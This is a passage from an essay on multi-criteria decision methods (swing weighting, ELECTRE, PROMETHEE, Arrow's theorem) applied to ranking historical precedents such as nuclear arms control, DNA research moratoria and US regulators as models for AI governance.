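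How much the scores on a criterion vary is also a poor guide to how much the criterion matters. The entropy method gives more weight to criteria with uneven scores, so it would have given a very high weight to the tail-risk column that Anderson-Samways and colleagues discarded, which mostly detected crop insurance. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) similarly object that principal component analysis produces weights that do not reflect the purpose of an index and are hard to explain. One index of market regulation used principal component analysis until its makers switched to a simpler method.

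*The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* (2024) proposes a compromise in which experts set a minimum and a maximum for each weight, and a computer then finds the weights within those limits that best separate the cases. This would have capped the weight on crop insurance. But spreading the candidates further apart does not help someone find a good model for an AI regulator. For a handful of precedents, swing weighting is the better default.

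### What a weight means for resemblance

Swing weighting needs some changes when the question is which precedent most resembles AI. The scores then measure closeness to AI, so each swing runs from the worst match to a perfect one. Assessors need to know what the comparison is for before they can judge which match matters most. For example, nuclear technology and AI both attract brilliant physicists, but that similarity is no reason to copy nuclear treaties.

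One answer is to weight each feature by how much it explains why the earlier regime worked. If inspections succeeded because inspectors could find and count the relevant equipment, the comparison should give a high weight to whether the equipment used for AI can also be found and counted. The weights therefore depend on which lesson someone wants to borrow.

One proposal is to inspect AI developers as arms control treaties inspect nuclear forces. Another is to pause some AI research, as biologists paused some DNA experiments in the 1970s. Inspections require something to inspect and parties that insist on them. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues attribute the strong verification in US–Soviet treaties to "political symmetry", meaning each side had the incentive and the ability to demand it from the other. A voluntary moratorium depends much less on either condition, but it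 requires researchers to agree that the danger is real and to trust the scientific bodies asking them to stop.

The closeness scores and weights below are invented. For physical assets, they assume the scale from 0 to 4 used earlier, with AI training at 3, nuclear weapons at 4 and DNA research at 1.

| Dimension | Closeness of nuclear weapons to AI | Closeness of DNA research to AI | Weight for inspections | Weight for a moratorium |
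|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assets that inspectors can find | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Rivals able and willing to check each other | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Researchers' agreement about the danger | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Scientific bodies that researchers trust | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| **Total for inspections** | **0.60** | **0.39** | | |
| **Total for a moratorium** | **0.31** | **0.36** | | |

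The same scores make nuclear weapons the closer match for someone considering inspections and DNA research the closer match for someone considering a moratorium. A government that looked only at the ranking would miss that DNA research's total for a moratorium is low, at 0.36, and that it matches AI poorly on agreement about the danger, the feature a moratorium needs most.

Closeness can also mislead when AI and a precedent share a weakness. Schwab's *Arms control trigger mechanisms* describes AI as a field that lacks adequate physical inspectability. If the panel agreed and lowered AI's score for physical assets from 3 to 1, the inspection total would fall from 0.60 to 0.35 for nuclear weapons and rise to 0.64 for DNA research. DNA research would then look like the better precedent for inspections because both it and AI would be hard to inspect. When the aim is to borrow a particular institution,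 it makes more sense to compare AI only with cases where that institution worked. The lower nuclear total is the useful result here, because it means the case for copying nuclear inspections would be weaker.

Weights of this kind rest on a claim about history, which can be wrong. In another analysis of arms control data, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) concludes that domestic politics is the binding constraint on agreements, especially whether anyone at home is willing to make sacrifices to keep them. If so, the table above omits the feature that deserves the most weight. People who set the weights should therefore write down the historical explanation behind each one, so that a historian can challenge it.

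### A verification score for 31 treaties

During a research sprint on arms control and AI governance at Uppsala University in April 2026, Miars and colleagues examined whether countries design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification.

The score combines six variables:

| Variable | What it covers | Weight |
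|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | Number of ways to check compliance | 2.0 |
| Access depth | How much inspectors may see | 2.0 |
| Automatic triggers | Whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Inspector independence | Whether a third party or the parties themselves carry out inspections | Not reported |
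| National technical means | Provisions on a country's own monitoring, such as by satellite | Not reported |

Miars and colleagues reject equal weighting because it would overvalue some parts of the system. They argue that the first four variables bear directly on checking weapons, while the other two are "institutional architecture" that matters but does not verify anything itself. Those two must therefore have weights below 1.5, so all six weights add up to between 7 and 10. Mechanism count and access depth then each make up 20% to 29% of the total, compared with 17% under equal weighting.

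| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Biological weapons are extremely dangerous, yet their treaty scores low because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Miars and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. For AI, they expect reporting requirements and checks triggered by specific events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data.

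Their argument for unequal weights is reasonable, but it concerns importance in general. Swing weighting would instead compare how much verification improves when going from the fewest mechanisms to the most with how much it improves when going from self-policing to fully independent inspectors. Someone who expects governments to cheat might well judge the second gain larger. Miars and colleagues make this easy to explore with an interactive tool, which few published comparisons offer. It opens with their own weights and lets users change them and see how the rankings change.

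The post announcing the results leaves out several things readers need to judge the scores. Besides the two missing weights, it does not explain how the team coded and scaled each variable, so it is unclear why the Biological Weapons Convention scored nearly 19 points. It reports no test of agreement between coders and no rankings under other weights. It also does not explain how the team chose the 31 agreements, although the current version of the database contains 128, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre.

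The post also claims that oversight in proportion to risk works best when it prioritises access depth and triggers. The score cannot support this claim, because the formula gives treaties higher scores for deep access and automatic triggers and does not measure whether anyone complied.

### Counting one thing twice

Two of the Uppsala variables, mechanism count and phase coverage, probably overlap. A treaty that covers weapons from production to destruction will usually need more mechanisms than one that covers only deployment, so the same provisions can raise both scores. Together, the two variables make up between 35% and 50% of the total weight.

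The RAND table has a similar problem. Nuclear technology gets a "Yes" for both high barriers to entry and controllable physical assets, partly because uranium is scarce and hard to process. With equal weights, this one fact would affect half of the total.

Overlap between criteria is sometimes justified. An agency with expert staff may also be better at catching companies that break the rules, but someone designing a regulator may want both for separate reasons. The test is whether a precedent that already has points for the first criterion would still deserve points for the second. In a table with only a few rows, this test is more informative than a correlation, which one unusual precedent could easily change.

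### Stated weight and real influence

In larger tables, analysts can measure how much each dimension influences the totals. Paruolo and colleagues define influence as the share of the variation in the totals that would disappear, on average, if every case had the same value on that dimension. When the relationship between the dimension and the total is linear, this share equals the squared correlation between the two.

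Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. All three scores vary by the same amount. Publication scores are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7. The influence on the overall rating is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 each for teaching and administration. The staff could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research.

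Differences in spread can have an even larger effect. If the three scores are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an influence of 0.78, while teaching and administration have 0.02 each. Min-max scaling does not prevent this, because cases can be spread out between 0 and 1 in one column and nearly all close to zero in another.

Published indices have the same problem. In the table below, the figures for the university ranking and the Resource Governance Index are shares of the total influence, so they can be compared with the weights. The figures for the Sustainable Society Index can be compared only with each other, because they are not shares.

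| Index | Dimension | Stated weight | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Times Higher Education* university ranking, 2008 | Ratio of teachers to students | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable world | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Resource Governance Index | Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.28 |

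The first three rows come from Paruolo and colleagues. The last two come from *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017), which examines an index of how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's makers gave reporting practices twice the weight of any other dimension because they considered them twice as important. But countries that report well also tend to have good safeguards, so the two dimensions had almost the same influence on the index.

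Becker and colleagues then searched for weights that would give reporting twice the influence of each of the other dimensions. The weights they found included −0.46 for safeguards, so a country would have lost points for improving its safeguards. When they allowed only positive weights, reporting received nearly all of the weight and still fell short of twice the influence.

A gap between weight and influence does not always need fixing. If every candidate regulator were equally independent of industry, independence would correctly have no influence on the ranking, however much it mattered. The weights would still be valid as exchange rates between dimensions. But the gap misleads people who take a weight of 0.4 to mean that the dimension determines 40% of the result, so an analyst with enough cases should publish the measured influence next to the weights.

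When two columns do count the same thing, the analyst can merge them or put them in a group that shares one weight. In the grouping method the Government Analysis Function describes, participants set weights within each group, compare the groups using the biggest swing in each, and then multiply each within-group weight by its group's weight. Suppose barriers to entry and controllable assets form a group with a weight of 0.3, and the assets get 0.6 of that. The assets then have a weight of 0.18 and the barriers 0.12. Uranium would affect 30% of the total instead of half.

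## Comparing precedents in pairs instead of adding scores

A government that wants to copy an inspection regime needs a precedent where inspectors had something to inspect. A precedent that lacks this feature should not win because it resembles AI slightly more on every other feature, but a weighted sum allows this. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two options, four equally weighted criteria and scores out of 10.

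| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Second | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The first option wins by 0.025 even though it scores 3.1 points lower on the fourth criterion. Raising the second option's score on the third criterion from 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the result, and no panel can score historical precedents that precisely.

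Outranking methods compare options two at a time and treat the dimensions somewhat like voters. Under the definition in the Department for Communities and Local Government's manual, one option outranks another if there are enough arguments that it is at least as good and no overwhelming reason to deny it. The department also makes a political argument for these methods, which is that an option that does very badly on one dimension often proves unacceptable because the people it would hurt lobby hard against it.

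### Majorities and vetoes

The best-known outranking methods are the ELECTRE family. Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2005), in an earlier survey also called *Electre Methods*, trace them to 1965, when engineers at the consultancy SEMA were using a weighted sum to choose new business activities for firms. The engineers noticed serious drawbacks and consulted Bernard Roy, who devised ELECTRE. Its first version tests whether precedent *a* outranks precedent *b* in four steps:

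1. Add up the weights of all the dimensions on which *a* scores at least as high as *b*. This total is the concordance.
2. Check that the concordance reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.6.
3. Look at the dimensions on which *b* scores higher, and find the largest gap. This is the discordance.
4. Check that the gap does not exceed a second threshold. If it does, it vetoes the claim that *a* outranks *b*, however large the majority.

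The analyst then tests whether *b* outranks *a*. If only one of them outranks the other, it is the better precedent. If each outranks the other, they tie, meaning they are about equally good. If neither outranks the other, they are incomparable, usually because their strengths are so different that the method does not trade them off.

The concordance threshold is usually at least 0.5. Bouyssou points out in *Outranking Methods* that a threshold of 1 would require unanimity, so one precedent could outrank another only by dominating it. Lowering the concordance threshold or raising the veto threshold produces more conclusions about which precedent outranks which, but makes those conclusions riskier.

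### Testing the three agencies

The table below applies the method to the scaled scores for the EPA, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, with each dimension weighted 0.2. The concordance threshold is 0.6, so an agency needs three of the five dimensions, and a gap above 0.5 is a veto. Anderson-Samways and colleagues did not make this calculation or the others below that use their data.

| Claim | Dimensions in favour | Concordance | Largest opposing gap | Result |
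|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA outranks SEC | Intensity, expertise, risk assessment, uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.22 (enforcement) | Accepted |
| SEC outranks EPA | Enforcement | 0.2 | 0.88 (intensity) | No majority |
| EPA outranks Federal Reserve | Intensity, enforcement, uncertainty | 0.6 | 0.65 (risk assessment) | Veto |
| Federal Reserve outranks EPA | Expertise, risk assessment | 0.4 | 0.92 (intensity) | No majority |
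| SEC outranks Federal Reserve | Intensity, enforcement, uncertainty | 0.6 | 0.81 (risk assessment) | Veto |
| Federal Reserve outranks SEC | Expertise, risk assessment | 0.4 | 0.85 (enforcement) | No majority |

The EPA outranks the SEC, and the Federal Reserve is incomparable with both. The weighted sum gave the EPA nearly twice the Federal Reserve's total, but the pairwise comparison cannot rank the two because the EPA has a weaker record on risk assessment.

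ELECTRE's first version then selects the smallest shortlist that includes, for every option left off, at least one that outranks it. Here, that shortlist is the EPA and the Federal Reserve. The Department for Communities and Local Government instead keeps only options that outrank at least one other and are not themselves outranked. Its rule would drop the Federal Reserve because it outranks no other agency, even though none outranks it. Someone choosing precedents to study should keep it, because an agency with unusual strengths may be the most instructive.

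The result depends heavily on the veto threshold. If the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the EPA outranks both the SEC and the Federal Reserve. If it rises above 0.81, the SEC also outranks the Federal Reserve, the opposite of their order in the weighted sum.

A veto also gives a badly measured dimension more influence. The Federal Reserve's lead on risk assessment probably comes largely from banking vocabulary. Risk assessment has only a fifth of the weight in the weighted sum, but with a veto it alone blocks the EPA from outranking the Federal Reserve. Later versions of ELECTRE let the analyst set a separate veto threshold for each dimension, or none, and only dimensions with trustworthy scores should have one.

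### Choosing thresholds and votes

Concordance depends only on which precedent scores higher, so stretching or squeezing a scale does not affect it. This suits scales defined by written descriptions, whose steps may be unequal. Vetoes, however, depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If the analyst takes logarithms of the counts for risk assessment, the EPA's gap behind the Federal Reserve shrinks from 0.65 to 0.15 and the SEC's from 0.81 to 0.24. Both vetoes disappear, and the method ranks the EPA first, the SEC second and the Federal Reserve third.

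An analyst can avoid this problem by defining a veto without arithmetic. As Bouyssou explains, the method needs only a list of the differences that count as large. On the scale for controllable physical assets, for example, a panel could decide that a precedent that scores 0 or 1 can never outrank one that scores 3 or 4.

Bouyssou suggests setting a veto threshold by first asking about an extreme case. For example, one agency might beat another on every dimension except enforcement, where it has never fined a large company and the other has the SEC's record. If the designer of an AI regulator still considers the first agency at least as good overall, enforcement needs no veto. If not, the analyst narrows the enforcement gap until the designer does, then sets the threshold slightly above that gap.

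The weights here are numbers of votes. Unlike the weights in a weighted sum, they do not depend on the range of each column, so an analyst should not reuse swing weights. Bouyssou would instead ask the designer which groups of dimensions should be enough to win. Suppose the designer says that, when no gap is large, an agency ahead on enforcement and expertise is better than one ahead on the other three dimensions. Enforcement and expertise must then have enough votes together to reach the concordance threshold, and the other three must not. The exact numbers do not matter as long as the same groups win.

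Figueira and colleagues say that none of these weights and thresholds has a "true value" to discover, because the analyst and the decision-maker construct them together. A verdict from one set of thresholds is therefore worth little until the analyst has tried others. In the government manual's example, with ten options and six criteria, two options lead under the initial thresholds, and tightening the thresholds four times does not separate them.

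The SEC gets a full vote against the Federal Reserve for intensity even though their scores are close, at 0.12 and 0.08. Later versions of ELECTRE add an indifference threshold, below which a difference does not count, and a preference threshold, above which it counts fully. If the difference falls between these thresholds, the lower-scoring precedent gets part of the vote.

ELECTRE III also replaces the all-or-nothing veto with discordance, *d*, that rises from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold. The result is a credibility between 0 and 1. It equals the concordance, *c*, unless discordance on some dimension is greater than *c*. For each such dimension, the analyst multiplies by:

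(1 − *d*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose the indifference, preference and veto thresholds are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.75. The EPA's gap of 0.65 on risk assessment then gives a discordance of *d* = (0.65 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.83. Concordance is still 0.6, so the credibility of the claim that the EPA outranks the Federal Reserve is 0.6 × 0.17 / 0.4, or about 0.25. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) puts the usual cut-off for accepting such a claim between 0.5 and 1. The claim is still rejected, but the credibility figure is more informative than a flat veto.

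### Net flows

Some decision-makers want a single figure for each precedent, which the main ELECTRE methods do not provide. *Electre-Score* (2019) proposes a way to add one, but PROMETHEE, another family of outranking methods, already produces one, called the net flow. In the simplest version, which Brans and colleagues, in *How to select and how to rank projects*, call the "usual criterion", any difference counts as a full preference. For each rival, the analyst adds the weights of the dimensions on which a precedent is ahead and subtracts the weights of those on which it is behind. The net flow is the average over all rivals:

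φ(*a*) = average over rivals *b* of (weights where *a* is ahead − weights where *b* is ahead)

The EPA gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 against the Federal Reserve and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 against the SEC, so its net flow, the average of the two, is +0.4. The SEC gets −0.6 against the EPA and +0.2 against the Federal Reserve, for a net flow of −0.2. The Federal Reserve gets −0.2 against each of the other two, so its net flow is also −0.2.

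The weighted sum hid this tie by putting the Federal Reserve slightly ahead of the SEC, thanks to its large margin on risk assessment.

Mareschal (2015), in *Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation*, shows that PROMETHEE net flows can order the options the same way as two simpler methods. If any difference, however small, counts as full preference, the order matches the Borda method, which ranks the options on each dimension and combines the ranks. If preference instead grows in proportion to the gap, across the full range of every dimension, the order matches the weighted sum. PROMETHEE therefore does not necessarily prevent compensation, because the analyst chooses how much the size of a gap matters.

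| How differences count | EPA | Federal Reserve | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference counts fully | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Differences up to 0.05 do not count, and larger ones count fully | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Differences count in proportion to their size | +0.33 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

The EPA leads in every row. The tie for second place depends on the SEC's 0.04 advantage on intensity and disappears if the analyst ignores differences that small.

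### Cycles and reversals

Majorities can go round in a circle. This happens in the agency data if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission joins the comparison and there are no vetoes:

| Winner | Loser | Dimensions on which the winner is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Federal Reserve | Intensity, enforcement, uncertainty |
| Federal Reserve | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Expertise, enforcement, risk assessment |
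| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | SEC | Intensity, expertise, risk assessment |

Each agency wins one comparison and loses another by three dimensions to two, so the results form a cycle and no ranking fits all three. A weighted sum cannot produce a cycle, because totals can always be ranked. Such cycles are closely related to Arrow's theorem, which the next section covers.

The first version of ELECTRE treats the members of a cycle as tied. A tie is hard to accept here because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's weighted sum is less than half that of either of the other two agencies, and its win over the SEC depends on having 2% more binding words. A veto at 0.5 breaks the cycle and leaves only the Federal Reserve's win over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

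PROMETHEE can also reverse the order of two precedents when others are added. If the Federal Reserve and the SEC are the only candidates and any difference counts fully, the SEC leads with a net flow of +0.2 against −0.2. Adding the EPA produces the tie, and adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well puts the Federal Reserve ahead, at −0.07 against −0.20. The order changes because each precedent's net flow is an average over the other precedents present. Rescaling the columns caused the earlier reversal with the weighted sum, but it has no effect here because only the order on each dimension matters.

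Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, found a similar problem in ELECTRE II and III, which turn the pairwise results into a ranking. In one example, which uses data on five possible sites for a wastewater plant in Ireland, they made the third-ranked site one point worse on every criterion and changed nothing else. The sites that had ranked first and second then tied for first.

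They explain that each option's rank depends on how convincingly it beats all the others. When a weak option gets worse, an option that used to beat it narrowly may beat it clearly and draw level with the top-ranked option. Wang and Triantaphyllou warn that this leaves some room for manipulation. For example, an advocate of one model for AI governance could add a poor precedent that their preferred model beats easily.

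Figueira and colleagues reply that a reversal shows that the comparison is fragile, and that the method was never meant to find a pre-existing true ranking. They add that a weighted sum can be stable and still meaningless if the numbers do not measure what the analyst assumes. The reply is reasonable for analysts who rerun the comparison with different precedents, but someone who sees only the final ranking cannot tell that it is fragile. Publishing the pairwise results is safer because, with fixed scales and thresholds, whether the EPA outranks the SEC does not depend on which other agencies are in the table.

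### Necessary features need a fixed standard

A veto stops a precedent from outranking a much stronger one, but it does not exclude a precedent that lacks a necessary feature. If none of the candidates for an inspection regime had anything to inspect, the gaps between them would be small, no veto would apply, and a useless precedent could still rank first.

The analyst can compare each precedent with a fixed standard instead of with the other precedents. ELECTRE Tri does this to sort precedents into categories, such as "study in depth" and "leave out". With the standard fixed, a precedent's category depends only on its own scores, so adding or removing other precedents cannot change it.

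Suppose an agency qualifies for further study if its scaled score is at least 0.10 on three or more of the five dimensions and no more than 0.05 short of that on any other, with the ends of the scales fixed. The EPA reaches 0.10 on all five dimensions. The Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each reach it on four. The Federal Reserve is 0.02 short on intensity and the SEC is 0.02 short on expertise, so both pass, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is 0.09 short on enforcement and fails. Someone designing a regulator that must confront large AI companies may want that result, but someone interested in how to license dangerous facilities should drop the enforcement requirement.

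The Department for Communities and Local Government prefers weighted scoring for most public decisions because non-specialists can follow it more easily and it leaves a clearer audit trail. According to Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, ELECTRE needs at least three criteria and works better with more than five, up to twelve or thirteen. The RAND table has only four. With equal weights, each has a quarter of the votes, so two precedents can easily split them evenly.

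Analysts can also use pairwise tests to check the precedent that leads a weighted sum. If it also outranks every rival under a range of reasonable thresholds, its win does not depend on small advantages offsetting a serious weakness. If a veto blocks it, the analyst should report which dimension triggered the veto and how large the gap is in the original units. For the EPA and the Federal Reserve, that means reporting the two counts of risk-assessment terms beside the scaled gap of 0.65.

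## Whether resemblances can be added up at all

Outranking limits how far a close match on one dimension can make up for a poor match on another, but it still combines the dimensions into a verdict. In *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, the philosopher Michael Morreau (2010) accepts that two things can be more or less alike in a particular respect, but argues that there is no good way to combine the respects into overall similarity. The argument comes from metaphysics, where philosophers use overall similarity to decide, for example, whether a ship is still the same ship after repairs. It applies equally to the claim that AI resembles nuclear technology more than it resembles the internet.

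### Dimensions as voters

Suppose we rank the precedents from most to least like AI on each dimension and treat each ranking as a vote. Some comparisons are then easy. In Vermeer's scenario of dangerous AI that anyone can build, encryption dominates the other precedents in the RAND table, so it is the closest to AI on the table's four features.

Dominance leaves most pairs unranked. Morreau imagines someone who walks and talks exactly like you but grew up in a travelling circus. A stranger with a more ordinary childhood resembles you more in that one respect, so your double does not dominate the stranger.

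An analyst could instead go by the majority of dimensions. The rankings below are invented.

| Dimension | Closest to AI | Next | Furthest from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Nuclear technology | DNA research | Internet |
| Openness of research | DNA research | Internet | Nuclear technology |
| Range of uses | Internet | Nuclear technology | DNA research |

Nuclear technology is closer to AI than DNA research is on possible harm and range of uses. DNA research is closer than the internet on possible harm and openness, and the internet is closer than nuclear technology on openness and range of uses. These comparisons form a cycle, like the one in the agency data, so no precedent is closest to AI overall. Requiring a larger majority does not prevent cycles in general. With ten precedents and ten dimensions in the same pattern, each precedent is closer to AI than the next on nine of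 the ten dimensions, and the comparisons still form a cycle.

Putting the dimensions in a strict order of priority avoids cycles. The analyst ranks the precedents on the most important dimension and uses the others only to break ties. But if physical assets came first, a precedent slightly closer to AI on assets would count as closer overall, however much it differed from AI on every other dimension.

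### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. The table restates Arrow's conditions in terms of dimensions and precedents, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible set of rankings. |
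| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | A precedent that is closer to AI than another on every dimension is closer overall. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two precedents depends only on how each dimension ranks those two. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no dimension on which being closer to AI always means being closer overall. |

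With three or more precedents, no rule meets all five conditions. Any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship has a "dictator", a single dimension that decides every comparison unless the two precedents tie on it.

Morreau adapts a short proof to similarity. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose every dimension ranks precedent X either first or last. X must then be first or last overall. If it were between A and C, with A ahead, one could put C ahead of A on every dimension without moving either of them past X. By independence, A would still be ahead of X and X ahead of C, so A would be ahead of C. By weak Pareto, C would be ahead of A, which is a contradiction.
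2. Start with X last on every dimension, and therefore last overall. Move it to first place on one dimension at a time. It ends up first overall, so on some dimension D the move takes it straight from last to first.
3. Take any two other precedents, with A ahead of C on D. Put X first on the dimensions that came before D, between A and C on D, and last on the rest. A against X now looks just as it did before X's jump, so A is ahead of X overall. X against C looks just as it did after the jump, so X is ahead of C. A is therefore ahead of C, whatever the other dimensions show.

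A similar argument covers comparisons with X itself.

Each method covered so far gives up one of the conditions or uses more information than rankings contain.

| Method | How it avoids the theorem |
|---|---|
| Dominance alone | Gives up ordering, because many pairs stay unranked |
| Majority of dimensions | Gives up ordering, because of cycles |
| First version of ELECTRE | Gives up ordering, because some pairs are incomparable |
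| PROMETHEE net flows | Gives up independence |
| Weighted sum with min-max scaling | Gives up independence, which is why rank reversal occurs |
| Strict priority | Accepts a dictator |
| Weighted sum on fixed scales | Uses distances as well as rankings |

### What rankings leave out

Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, independently found the same problem in statements such as "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." On the philosopher David Lewis's theory, this is true if some possible world with both the button press and the holocaust is more like the actual world than any world with the press but no holocaust. If this overall likeness depends only on how worlds rank in separate respects, Arrow's theorem applies to it.

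Kroedel and Huber, unlike Morreau, think measuring distances solves the problem. They imagine a department that hires Alice because of her publications, and ask which of two other candidates has a record more similar to hers.

| Candidate | Books | Articles, if Alice has 40 | Articles, if Alice has 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| Brenda | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| Charlotte | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Charlotte is always closer to Alice on books and Brenda is always closer on articles, so the rankings never change. Yet Brenda's record is more like Alice's when Charlotte is 40 articles short, and Charlotte's is more like Alice's when she is only two short. A rule based only on rankings must give the same answer in both cases, but a weighted sum of the gaps gives the right answer in each, as long as one book counts for between 3 and 39 articles.

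Morreau shows that the theorem still holds when numbers replace rankings, if every dimension has an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which the unit and zero point are arbitrary. If two precedents score 0.9 and 0.2 on one dimension, a different unit and zero point could make the scores 0.9 and 0.8, turning a large lead into a small one. For any two precedents, such scores therefore contain no more information than a ranking, and independence means that the rule cannot use the other precedents' scores. The analyst also needs to know how much a point on one dimension is worth on another, just as the department needs to know how many articles a book is worth. Weights specify this, but someone still has to justify them.

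### Grades in a shared vocabulary

Scales can be comparable without being numerical. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) considers how scientists choose between theories using criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. It proposes grading every theory on every criterion in the same words, from "excellent" to "poor", and taking each theory's median grade. Adding up points for grades would also avoid Arrow's theorem, but Boyer-Kassem objects that nothing justifies giving, say, 7 points to "very good" and 5 to "good".

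A panel could grade how well each precedent matches AI. The invented grades below fit the rankings that produced the cycle.

| Dimension | Nuclear technology | DNA research | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Openness of research | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Range of uses | Good | Poor | Very good |
| **Median** | **Good** | **Fair** | **Fair** |

Nuclear technology now leads, but all three precedents would tie if the panel had been stricter about range of uses and had called the internet's match "good" and nuclear technology's "fair". Each precedent would then have one "good", one "fair" and one "poor". Nuclear technology's lead therefore depends on "good" meaning the same for range of uses as for possible harm. Morreau warns in *Grading in Groups* that combined grades often fail to reflect a group's opinion when its members have different thresholds for the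 same grade, and that Arrow's problem can then return. A panel grading precedents needs consistent thresholds across dimensions as well as raters.

### Restricting the cases

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to imposing this requirement on moral values, arguing that a criterion's ranking of the same options cannot change, as a voter's can. The history of precedents is fixed too, so an analyst's rule might need to work for only one table of rankings.

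Some restrictions prevent cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by the economist Duncan Black for an odd number of voters. Majority voting always produces a ranking if the options can be arranged along a line so that every voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. With three precedents and no ties, this is possible whenever at least one precedent is not the worst match on any dimension, but in the cycle above each precedent is the worst match on one.

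However, knowledge of history is not fixed. Panels disagree about scores, and an analyst who wants to try other plausible scores needs a rule that can handle them all. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, add that similar impossibility results hold even for one fixed set of facts, provided that the options are varied enough and the rule uses only their scores. A table of four precedents has far less variety than those results assume, so the analyst can check it for cycles under each set of scores the panel considers plausible.

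### Dimensions on different types of scale

Hedden and Nebel mainly address a harder version of the problem, in which the dimensions have different types of scale, as they often do in tables of precedents. Cost has a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" makes sense. Agreement among researchers about a danger may have only an ordinal scale, which shows whether there is more or less agreement but not how much more.

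The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for such mixtures. It assumes that the dimensions fall into at least two groups and that scores in different groups cannot be compared. Besides conditions like Arrow's, it requires that tiny changes in scores do not overturn a clear result, and that the ranking stays the same when each group's scores are rescaled in a way their type of scale allows. Under these conditions, one group must determine the ranking, and the other dimensions cannot even break ties. If cost and researchers' agreement were the two groups, one of them would have no effect on the ranking.

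Hedden and Nebel reject comparing scores across groups as a solution. They think it makes no sense, for example, to compare how free a country's elections are with how well it protects civil liberties. They also reject letting tiny changes overturn results, because the rules that remain still give some dimensions extreme and arbitrary priority.

They reject the condition about rescaling instead, because it treats a change of units and a change in the world as the same thing. If every cost in a table doubles, either someone has switched to a currency worth half as much or everything costs twice as much. A sensible rule should ignore a switch of currency, but there is no general reason for it to ignore a real doubling of costs. A rule can therefore attach a weight to an actual amount, such as a billion dollars, and convert that amount when the currency changes. Munda and Nardo's weight for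 GDP works this way.

If this is right, the theorem does not rule out combining different types of scale, but it leaves a great many possible rules, and Hedden and Nebel do not say which is correct. Their example rule, which they stress they are not recommending, assigns numbers to the ordinal dimension and sets a reference amount for each of the others. An analyst comparing precedents still has to choose those numbers and amounts.

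### Control of assets against cost

Suppose governments have strong control over the physical assets needed to train leading AI models. Precedent P also had strong control but cost ten times as much as AI, and the panel scores its closeness on cost at 0.7. Precedent Q cost the same as AI but had only some control. If "none", "some" and "strong" are scored 0, 1 and 2, Q's closeness on control is 0.5. With equal weights, P is closer to AI overall, by 0.85 to 0.75. If the same words are scored 0, 8 and 10, Q's closeness on control rises to 0.8, and Q is closer overall, by 0.90 to 0.85. Both scales keep the words in order, and the words give no reason to prefer either scale, so the distance between "some" and "strong" control cannot yet be compared with a distance in cost.

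Morreau suspects that most dimensions are like this. If someone who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to your temperature would they have to be to resemble you as much as before? Morreau finds it hard to believe that there is even a rough answer.

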